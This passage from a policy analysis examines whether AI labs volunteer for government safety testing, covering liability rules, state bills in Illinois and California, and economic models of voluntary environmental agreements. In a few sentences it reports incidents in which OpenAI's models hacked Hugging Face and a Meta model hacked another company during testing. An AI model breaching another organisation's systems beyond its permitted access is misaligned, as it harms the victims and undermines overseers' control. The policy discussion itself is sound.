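If courts considered only what the lab knew, the lab would save $8 million by staying ignorant, because an untested lab could reasonably leave out the filter and would pay nothing when the harm occurred. Shavell found that this problem disappears under strict liability, because the company bears the full cost of its ignorance. It also disappears under negligence if courts correctly judge whether the company should have obtained the information.

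American courts ask what a reasonable company would have found out, but a lab cannot be sure how a jury will answer. With these figures, a lab gains by testing only if it expects at least a 40% chance that a court would blame it for not testing. That chance should rise as it becomes normal for leading labs to test for hacking skills, because the RAND study found that labs face more liability when they neglect the industry leaders' safety practices.

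Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of the researchers behind the RAND study, is less optimistic in an article for the Yale Journal on Regulation. He expects the threat of liability to discourage labs from investigating and disclosing new and poorly understood risks, and doubts that any change in liability rules could adequately solve the problem. Society depends heavily on the labs to discover these risks. A court would struggle to blame a lab for skipping a test if nobody outside the lab knew the test was worth running. Government evaluators can help because they choose some of the tests, which gives courts a second source of information.

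A law that forces companies to publish their test results can also lead them to test less. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed how in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). In their model, a seller can test its product, but buyers cannot tell whether it has done so. If publishing is optional, buyers who hear nothing suspect that the seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller has to test and publish to remove the suspicion. If the law requires the seller to publish any result it has, buyers can take silence to mean that it never tested, so the seller can safely skip testing.

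Polinsky and Shavell reached a related conclusion in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, companies pay to learn about the risks of their products. Under a voluntary rule, they can publish good news and withhold bad news, so information is worth more to them and they acquire more of it. Under a mandatory rule, customers learn everything the companies know, but the companies learn less. Either rule can be better for society when companies face no liability or are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, the two rules work equally well, because customers expect compensation for any harm and companies gain nothing by hiding a risk.

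California's SB 53 solves only part of this problem. Large developers must look for catastrophic risks, but they write their own plans for assessing them, so a lab worried about bad results could choose easier tests. That is harder when a government evaluator chooses the tests, which may give regulators good reason to want one and worried labs good reason to avoid it.

Labs have a commercial reason to learn about some dangers. The skills a model needs to hack into software are close to the programming skills that customers pay for, so a lab that measured one would probably learn something about the other. Labs have less commercial reason to find out whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, so they are probably more tempted to stay ignorant of biological risks than of hacking risks.

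### Evidence from polluters

Under a 1995 policy meant to overcome the fear of self-incrimination, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives the punitive part of a fine if a company discovers its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rules.

Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared the violations that companies reported under the policy with those that the EPA found through normal enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. Companies may have avoided looking for serious violations, or found them and fixed them without reporting them. Companies willing to audit themselves may also have had fewer serious violations in the first place.

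The policy reduces the EPA's own penalties but does not protect a company from lawsuits by people it has harmed, so a company risks the most when it reports violations that hurt people. An AI lab faces a similar risk with CAISI, which can promise discretion but cannot limit what a court might order the lab to pay. If labs respond like the companies in Pfaff and Sanchirico's study, they will share small flaws readily and be more careful about sharing a finding that could cost them billions. But labs have less control over what the government finds out than the polluters did, because evaluators run their own tests on the model.

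### The shield OpenAI supported

In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have offered labs much stronger protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model's risks. It could skip these steps if it did not reasonably foresee that a new model would be materially different from one it had already evaluated.

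A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield therefore probably would not have protected a lab if a hacker used its model to attack a power grid. Oddly, the bill would also have made it harder to sue over larger harms. If a model helped someone make a weapon that killed 60 people, their families could sue the lab for carelessness, but if the weapon killed 200, they would have to prove that the lab was at least reckless.

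Government testing was one way to earn this protection. A developer with a suitable safety protocol would count as complying if it signed an agreement that let a federal agency study its models and evaluate dangers such as cyber and biological risks. The agreement also had to let the government release information about its evaluations of publicly available models. CAISI's original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for publishing results, so the labs might have needed new terms.

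Under SB 3444, a developer would not have had to pass the evaluation or fix the problems it revealed. But a court might have found a lab reckless for ignoring an alarming result, and the lab would then have lost its liability shield. The bill would therefore have given labs a good reason to sign a testing agreement and some reason to take the results seriously.

OpenAI told lawmakers that it wanted to avoid a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" (PPC Land, 2026). *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI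 and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

Legal scholars were also critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law typically holds companies liable for highly dangerous activities regardless of their state of mind. Gabriel Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it asked for so little in return for near-total protection. PPC Land compares the bill with the law on nuclear accidents, which makes companies liable regardless of intent and led to industry-funded insurance pools. The pools paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Weil points out that nuclear companies also have to follow detailed safety rules based on a good understanding of the risks, an understanding that doesn't yet exist for AI.

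OpenAI's support suggests that it took the risk of catastrophic liability seriously and would accept government testing as part of a deal to reduce that risk. This does not explain why OpenAI first agreed to testing in August 2024, when no such deal was on offer. Anthropic signed an agreement at the same time and later opposed the shield, so at least one lab was willing to be tested without it.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping protection from liability. The Senate never voted on the bill. On 22 May 2026 it went back to the committee that assigns legislation, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

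Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are following the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

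SB 315 gives labs no legal protection, but it does not expose them to new private lawsuits either. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that amendments, based partly on requests from Anthropic, clarified that the bill created no civil liability. Victims can still sue under ordinary tort law. OpenAI's support for SB 315 shows that it would accept compulsory outside audits without the protection it had wanted.

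### California removes the legal defence

California considered a similar exchange in SB 813, which would have let private organisations certify AI models. The first version would have let a developer defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified at the time, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The defence failed only if the developer had committed intentional misconduct. Unlike SB 3444, this version set no minimum number of deaths or injuries, so it could have blocked a suit over one person's death.

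The committee's staff warned that immunity discourages people from taking care and leaves victims to bear losses they did not cause. They also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The state's attorney general would choose the certifiers but could not change their plans for judging models, so a developer could have gained strong protection in court even if its certifier's standards were low.

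The committee approved the bill 10–0, but lawmakers soon weakened the defence. By May 2025, the bill would only have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and a plaintiff could have rebutted that presumption with evidence, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By January 2026, the presumption was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The industry group TechNet then complained that the proposal lacked "clear incentives". Without protection from lawsuits, developers had less reason to pay for certification.

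The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 does not include the legal defence. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

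This is close to the ordinary American rule on compliance. A Pennsylvania judge might keep a qualifying audit from a jury, but this rule should make that harder for a California judge. It could help plaintiffs as well as labs, since an audit may contain warnings that the lab ignored. A CAISI test would not automatically qualify, so a lab that wants to rely on the system will probably need a separate audit. The state has until January 2028 to develop the system.

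## Does volunteering keep mandatory rules away?

California's new law lets developers skip an audit, and the federal testing framework also depends on their consent. A lab that prefers voluntary arrangements to a mandate may cooperate in the hope of preserving them. In the worked example based on Ball and Frazier's argument, the chance of preserving them was worth $20 million to the lab.

Nobody has measured whether volunteering keeps mandatory rules away in AI, but economists have studied similar bargains with polluters for decades. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) trace voluntary pollution programmes to Japan in the 1960s, where they supplemented national law at the local level. Mazurek's *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms* counted 42 voluntary initiatives that the EPA and industry trade organisations had developed in the United States since 1988.

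### How much effort a threat can buy

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli set out an influential model of these bargains in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and published it in a journal as *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator offers a company an agreement. If the company refuses, lawmakers may or may not impose a mandate. The company accepts only if

cost of the voluntary measure ≤ probability of a mandate × cost of the mandate

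If a mandate would cost a lab $200 million and has a 25% chance of passing, the lab will spend at most $50 million on a voluntary scheme. If the chance is only 5%, it will spend at most $10 million, so a weak threat produces a weak scheme. Nentjes and de Vries (2011) point out in *On Coordination of Abatement in Voluntary Agreements* that if the threat isn't credible, companies save nothing by agreeing, so there will be no agreement.

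The $50 million is the most the lab would accept, and the actual cost depends on bargaining. Suppose the mandate would require ten weeks of government testing, and that the lab's cost rises with the square of the delay, so each extra week costs more than the last. If ten weeks would cost $200 million, five weeks would cost $50 million and two and a half weeks $12.5 million. The lab would therefore agree to five weeks at most. An official who cares only about the average amount of testing would accept anything above two and a half weeks, which is the average from a 25% chance of ten weeks. Both sides would prefer any deal between these limits to waiting for Congress.

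A tough official would get close to five weeks, while a tough lab would keep it close to two and a half. The official might settle for even less, because passing a law takes work that an agreement avoids. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) includes this saving in its model and finds that the company's commitment grows with the regulator's bargaining power. When a regulator negotiates with several companies, one may have most of the influence. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) finds that the company with the most aggressive attitude to environmental control essentially determines the outcome. If AI labs bargain in the same way, the federal framework probably reflects the wishes of whichever lab was most willing to walk away from the negotiations.

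Segerson and Miceli found that a regulator and a single company can always reach a deal that benefits both. But they assumed that the deal would remove the threat of legislation, and CAISI can't promise that because it doesn't control Congress or the states. If a mandate would cost a lab $200 million, an agreement that eliminated a 25% chance of one would be worth $50 million to the lab, but an agreement that only reduced the chance to 20% would be worth $10 million.

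State legislation suggests that the effect is limited. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to federal testing in August 2024, and California, New York and Illinois passed AI safety laws anyway. But none of those laws requires labs to give their models to a government tester before release, so cooperation may have helped prevent that mandate.

### Volunteering to discourage opponents

New rules usually need someone to campaign for them, and campaigns are expensive. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argued that companies can use voluntary restraint to persuade their opponents that a campaign isn't worth the trouble, because opponents gain less from a law when companies already do more. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat was greater. This measure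 is indirect, since people who join such groups may also put pressure on companies as customers or neighbours.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, calculated how much an industry would have to volunteer. In their model, a group campaigns only if the chance of success, multiplied by what the law would add, is greater than the cost of campaigning. An industry can therefore prevent the campaign by volunteering

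V = M − k/p

where M is the effort the law would require, k is the cost of the campaign and p is the chance that it succeeds.

For a single lab, suppose again that the law would require ten weeks of testing and cost the lab $200 million. Suppose also that the group values one extra week of testing as much as a campaign would cost it.

| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Voluntary testing needed to prevent it | Cost of volunteering | Expected cost of waiting for the law |
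|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.3 weeks | $22 million | $30 million |
| 50% | 8 weeks | $128 million | $100 million |
| 90% | 8.9 weeks | $158 million | $180 million |

The lab volunteers when the law is unlikely or almost certain, but not when the odds are even. If the law has a 15% chance of passing, a small concession is enough to discourage the campaigners. At 90%, the lab would have to do nearly everything the law requires anyway, and volunteering lets it do slightly less. At 50%, it would have to offer eight weeks of testing to prevent a law that might never pass, so it risks the law instead.

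A stronger threat can therefore lead to less volunteering, although Lyon and Maxwell say most economists and policymakers assume the opposite. Companies may also volunteer more when they don't know how determined their opponents are, because they want to discourage even the keenest campaigners. Lyon and Maxwell suggest this could explain why American companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions while President George W. Bush opposed mandatory limits. It could also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024, when Congress was not close to requiring it, although several other motives could explain that too.

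Voluntary measures can also weaken officials' bargaining position. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator decides how hard to push for a law by comparing it with what the company already does. A lab that adopts its own safety measures before negotiations begin gives officials less reason to push. This weakens the threat of a law, so the lab can negotiate a smaller commitment than if it had done nothing beforehand. The lab gains from this tactic only if the regulator is a tough negotiator, because a weak one would have given it good terms anyway.

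The same early measures benefit society if the regulator can legislate but cannot make a deal, because they stay in place even if the law fails. Fleckinger and Glachant's results also depend on the regulator being able to make a law more likely to pass. If the regulator can influence only how strict the law is, the company's early measures make society neither better nor worse off.

### Everyone gains, but only the volunteer pays

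If labs persuade Congress not to regulate the industry, every lab benefits, including any that did nothing to help. Suppose a mandate would cost each of five labs $200 million. Signing a testing agreement costs a lab $20 million and makes the mandate three percentage points less likely. Each signature saves the five labs an expected $30 million in total, but the lab that signs gets only $6 million of this. Every lab therefore refuses, even though each would be $10 million better off if they all signed.

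This is the free-rider problem, and Segerson and Miceli found that it makes a voluntary agreement less likely. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) shows that an agreement can still form despite it, using an example of two identical companies. Each emits 10 units of pollution, and the regulator wants to reduce the total from 20 to 16. If they don't reach this target voluntarily, both will have to pay a tax of $4 per unit. The table gives their profits after any tax.

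| | Company B volunteers | Company B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Company A volunteers | A earns $96, B earns $96 | A earns $84, B earns $100 |
| Company A does nothing | A earns $100, B earns $84 | A earns $64, B earns $64 |

If company B does nothing, company A is better off making the whole cut itself than letting the tax come in, but if B volunteers, A is better off doing nothing. In the stable outcome, one company makes the whole cut and the other pays nothing. They still meet the target, but one deep cut costs more in total than two shallow ones.

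This outcome is less likely with AI testing. One company can cut pollution for the whole industry, but officials learn little about xAI's model by testing OpenAI's. They therefore want every leading lab to take part, and a lone refusal would stand out. If refusing made a mandate 15 percentage points more likely, it would cost the lab an expected $30 million, so the lab would pay the $20 million to join.

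Developers of open models can free-ride more easily because the federal framework excludes those models. They share any political benefit that closed labs gain by volunteering, without having to wait for their own models to be tested.

Companies can also join a scheme and then do very little. Delmas and Keller (2005) studied whether this free-riding, in programmes that do not punish it, depended on an organisation's reasons for joining. A lab could free-ride by giving evaluators too little time or by ignoring their findings.

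### Pledges in an AI race

One way to discourage free-riding is to punish companies that break a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models how this could work in a race to build a powerful AI system. In each round, a company can work safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is free and faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, and companies that finish together share it. A company that worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained. Over time, companies tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

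The best strategy depends on the risk of disaster. In most of the simulations, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. When the prize is large and the risk is below about 33%, two unsafe companies expect to earn more than two safe ones, because their extra speed makes up for the occasional disaster. In the model, unsafe work is therefore the better outcome for everyone. When the risk is above about 78%, companies learn to work safely without any outside pressure. Between these levels, both companies would be better off if they worked safely, but competition pushes them to work unsafely.

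Slowing down every company that works unsafely, as a punishment, can cause problems. When the risk is low, effective punishment stops companies from taking risks that are worthwhile in the model. When the risk is in the middle range, weak punishment still leaves a lot of unsafe work.

Han and colleagues instead let companies decide whether to pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both companies make it, and only a company that breaks it faces punishment, from its rival or from an outside institution. When the risk is low, most companies decline to pledge and race openly. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful companies make the pledge, keep it and punish rivals that break it. They also race against any company that refuses to pledge, so refusing brings no advantage. Pledges therefore do better than blanket punishment across the three levels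 of risk, though some companies still make false promises when punishment is inefficient.

These conclusions depend on counting only the companies' own gains and losses. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), a later extension of the model, states that society prefers whatever gives the AI companies the highest total payoff. That total would exclude the losses of a hospital whose computer network went down in an AI-assisted attack. At a 30% risk of disaster, the model favours racing because the companies expect to profit, but people who would suffer from the disaster without sharing the prize would surely disagree. If the model counted their losses, it would offer much less support for letting companies opt out. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may need to prioritise reducing risk when the harm to others is large.

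The model also assumes that someone can punish a broken pledge, but CAISI cannot, and a lab's rivals have no right to slow it down. If labs adopted the model's other option, in which careful companies race against those that refuse to pledge, the public would be less safe.

Bova and colleagues add private regulators of varying quality to the model of the race. In the middle range of risk, companies take safety precautions if they see that a regulator has invested enough to catch unsafe work, and skip them otherwise. CAISI's budget of about $15 million a year may be too small to have this effect on companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

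### What happened in other industries

The EPA's 33/50 programme, launched in 1991, asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Releases fell by half ahead of schedule. Xepapadeas (2004) called the programme a success, citing early research by Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon, and noted that it operated under a background threat of legislation.

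Other researchers later disputed how much of the fall was due to the programme. Because the EPA measured progress from 1988, the total included three years of reductions from before the programme began. Companies already planning to cut their releases also had an easy reason to join. Comparing participants with other companies solves this problem only if researchers can also account for why some joined and others did not.

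The EPA said that taking part in 33/50 was "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would get neither extra scrutiny for refusing nor relief for joining, according to Innes and Sam (2008). A later EPA programme, Performance Track, offered participants explicit rewards such as less frequent reporting and faster reviews of some permits. After the export controls on Anthropic, few labs would expect the federal AI framework to be as neutral as 33/50.

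The chemical industry started its own scheme, Responsible Care, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. In "Green Firms Bearing Gifts" (*Regulation*, 2003), the economist Thomas Lyon cites an industry survey in which Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as tobacco and nuclear power companies. The industry's main trade association therefore required every member to follow health, safety and environmental codes. Its former president Fred Webber called the scheme "the industry's franchise to operate".

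Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the codes worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared toxic releases from members' and non-members' plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for plant size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of real penalties, which let companies benefit from the scheme's reputation without making the effort. This does not prove that joining made companies worse, because the companies that joined may have differed in other ways.

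Responsible Care did not stop Congress from acting. The American chemical industry adopted the scheme in 1988, and two years later Congress ordered the EPA to write rules on preventing chemical accidents. Even a scheme that does little for safety could keep regulation away if lawmakers believed in it, so those rules might have been stricter or come sooner without Responsible Care, but it's hard to know.

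The nuclear industry's scheme had stronger enforcement. In 1979, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear power, not just the company that ran the plant. Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that operated a nuclear plant joined. INPO inspects and grades each plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

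INPO also works alongside a regulator that can close plants. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the owner made major changes only after the shutdown. American plants became much more reliable in the decades after Three Mile Island, but the commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO was not responsible for all of the improvement. INPO probably worked better because the industry was always subject to mandatory regulation as well.

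In some cases volunteering has led to stricter rules. DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1988 it promised to stop making them by 1999, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely. According to Lyon, DuPont's promise was widely credited with encouraging the tighter rules by showing that CFCs were cheaper to replace than regulators had thought. DuPont gained the most from the change because it was well ahead of its rivals in developing substitutes.

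Labs could have a similar effect without intending to. Each government test completed without delaying a launch makes it harder to argue that compulsory testing would be a heavy burden. A lab that finds testing easy might welcome this if it expects its rivals to struggle.

Voluntary schemes can also follow a failed attempt to regulate, which makes them look more effective than they are. The Clinton administration proposed an energy tax in early 1993, gave it up by June because of political resistance, and offered subsidies and voluntary programmes instead later that year. Opponents had already defeated the tax, but someone who saw only the result might conclude that volunteering had kept it away. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that such programmes may be "weak tools" for when stronger measures are politically impossible.

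The June 2026 executive order fits this pattern at least partly. The White House might have chosen a voluntary framework even if no lab had cooperated with CAISI, because there were doubts about the president's legal power and lobbying against the draft.

### How AI labs compare

Labs resemble nuclear operators in that one company's accident could bring new rules for all of them. If someone used one lab's model in a serious attack, Congress would probably regulate every frontier lab, especially if nobody could tell whose model it was. This gives labs a reason to care about each other's safety.

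But most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they had little reason to hide good ideas from each other. They could share inspection results and lend staff to review one another's plants. AI labs compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector from a rival could learn valuable secrets. A lab might also gain from another's accident if customers switched to its model before any new rules arrived. Government evaluators avoid part of this problem because they have no product to sell.

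Labs also have outside testers, which Responsible Care lacked in its early years. But because the federal framework is secret, other labs and the public can't easily tell whether a participant is doing what it promised. A lab that did the minimum could have as good a reputation as one that took the tests seriously.

Voluntary testing is weakest on enforcement. INPO could count on insurers to charge more for badly run nuclear plants and on a regulator to close the worst ones. Neither CAISI nor insurers put comparable pressure on AI labs. Export controls are severe enough to frighten a lab, but they are a poor substitute for a predictable penalty because the government used them against a company that had been cooperating.

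## Have labs asked for voluntary or mandatory testing?

A lab that volunteers for testing to keep mandatory rules away can be expected to oppose those rules when lawmakers propose them. OpenAI opposed them in 2024 and 2025, but in June 2026 it began asking for mandatory testing. Anthropic was more willing to accept binding rules from the start, and the other labs have committed to less.

### California's 2024 bill

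In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers test their largest models for catastrophic dangers before release. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply. Developers would have run the tests themselves, so the bill did not mandate government testing, but it was much stricter than anything labs then faced in the United States.

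OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, arguing that it would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's main argument was that the federal government, not the states, should regulate AI. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. The blogger jeanne-s points out that the bill also called for third-party audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, all of which OpenAI asked Congress for less than two years later.

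OpenAI sent Wiener its objections to SB 1047 on 21 August 2024. Eight days later, it announced its testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, and Sam Altman wrote that it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. The agreement presumably took more than eight days to negotiate, so OpenAI may not have planned it as a response to the bill. But Altman's comment shows that the company already saw federal testing as an alternative to state rules.

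Anthropic signed a federal agreement at the same time but took a different position on the bill. In July it asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. After Wiener made many of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. He did not endorse the bill, but his letter shows that Anthropic was not trying to avoid all mandatory rules.

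### Testing in exchange for relief from state law

Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025, AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to arguing for policies that would help them grow and beat China. That month, responding to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share their models with the federal government in return for protection from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, suggested that the US AI Safety Institute could be the main point of contact, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

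OpenAI made a more specific offer to Newsom in August 2025, while California lawmakers were considering SB 53, Wiener's second attempt. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed either a parallel set of rules, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI, or a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency such as CAISI.

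This is the most direct evidence that a lab offered voluntary testing as a substitute for regulation. OpenAI already had an agreement with CAISI and had announced it would sign the European code, so it would have complied with the state's rules without doing anything more. Lehane did not propose a minimum standard for the federal agreement or explain what would happen if a company later withdrew.

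The offer also changes the calculation in Ball and Frazier's argument. In the earlier example, testing cost the lab $40 million. If signing a testing agreement also saved the lab $60 million in the cost of complying with state laws, the lab would be $20 million better off, even if testing did nothing for its reputation.

Lehane reasonably argued that federal evaluators could run tests that a state could not, because some require classified information. But SB 53 mostly requires labs to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and a CAISI test does neither. OpenAI (2025) also warned in its public summary of the letter that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. Newsom signed SB 53 in September without the exemption. The law lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but it does not let labs substitute a testing agreement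 for the law's other requirements.

OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before the signing, although it too preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. Amodei later said that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He also criticised a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, because it offered no federal standard to replace state rules. The Senate had rejected that proposal by 99 votes to 1.

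### Europe's code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised other parts of Europe's rules as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law it was meant to implement.

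Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign. Signing gives them an accepted way to show that they have done so. Meta, which did not sign, must still obey the act but has to prove its compliance another way. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a lab wanted to be regulated, since refusing would not have freed it from the law.

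The safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose serious risks. A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. The evaluators can be private organisations. Four of the leading American labs and xAI have therefore accepted outside evaluation in Europe under a legal threat, but not a duty to give every new model to a government tester.

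### OpenAI asks for a mandate

In its blueprint for a federal framework, published on 2 June 2026, OpenAI argued that the world needed "more than voluntary commitments". It proposed a compulsory test by CAISI, which could recommend changes but not block a release. The lab would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) repeated that Congress should override state laws on the same risks once a federal system was in place.

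OpenAI asked for mandatory testing seven weeks before it admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The July incident therefore cannot explain why OpenAI first asked for it, although Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April might.

The Institute for Security and Technology warned that if Congress overrode state laws before CAISI had test methods that worked, labs would for a time face neither state rules nor a functioning federal test. It estimated that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, almost seven times its current funding, but expected a shortage of experts to remain a problem.

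In mid-July, OpenAI still wanted states to do less. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) warned them against "policy creep" and argued that they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. The post came out six days before OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. In its June blueprint, OpenAI had proposed reporting only incidents involving "deployed models", which would have left out the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web, SB 53 did not cover the breach either. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure 18 days before OpenAI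 did. California's legislative session was about to end, so lawmakers had little time to act on OpenAI's request.

OpenAI made its strongest appeal on 9 September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. The company also endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 on independent assessments, after the legislature had passed them. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had earlier declined to back some of these bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

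Less than a week later, OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. This was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessments, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced the bill in July with five co-sponsors from both parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it was drawn from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act. The bill's requirements depend on the developer's size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

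OpenAI had accepted mandatory testing in principle before the July incident. Afterward, it wanted rules sooner, wanted them to cover unreleased models, and was more willing to let states act.

### Where the other labs stood

Anthropic published its own proposal eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted President Trump's voluntary testing order to become a mandatory one covering cyber and biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) quotes him as wanting to go "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation".

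Anthropic's detailed plan (2026) would require large developers to hire independent evaluators within six months of the law's passage. A government agency could take over some or all of this work later, once it had the skills. The agency could also fine labs, with larger fines for companies with higher global revenue. In some versions of the plan, it could stop a lab from releasing more models, either directly or by going to court.

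Under Anthropic's plan, labs that complied with federal rules would get no immunity from lawsuits, and Congress could override state safety laws only by passing a federal law at least as strong as the plan. A year earlier, OpenAI had wanted a voluntary agreement to count as compliance with state law.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed starting with voluntary testing. He wanted an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), labs would share their models up to 30 days before release, and formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests had proved effective. Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026.

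Microsoft has been less specific. Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the Hassabis proposal "important" and that Altman also praised it. Praising a proposal requires little of a company, and this one would let companies wait before accepting binding rules.

There is less evidence that Meta and xAI wanted mandatory testing. xAI agreed to CAISI testing in May 2026, and Musk's support for SB 1047 suggests that he did not object to mandatory safety rules in principle. Meta refused the European code but attended the August meeting at which companies accepted the federal testing framework. That summer, one of Meta's own models hacked another company during testing.

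### One voluntary pact and two mandatory bills

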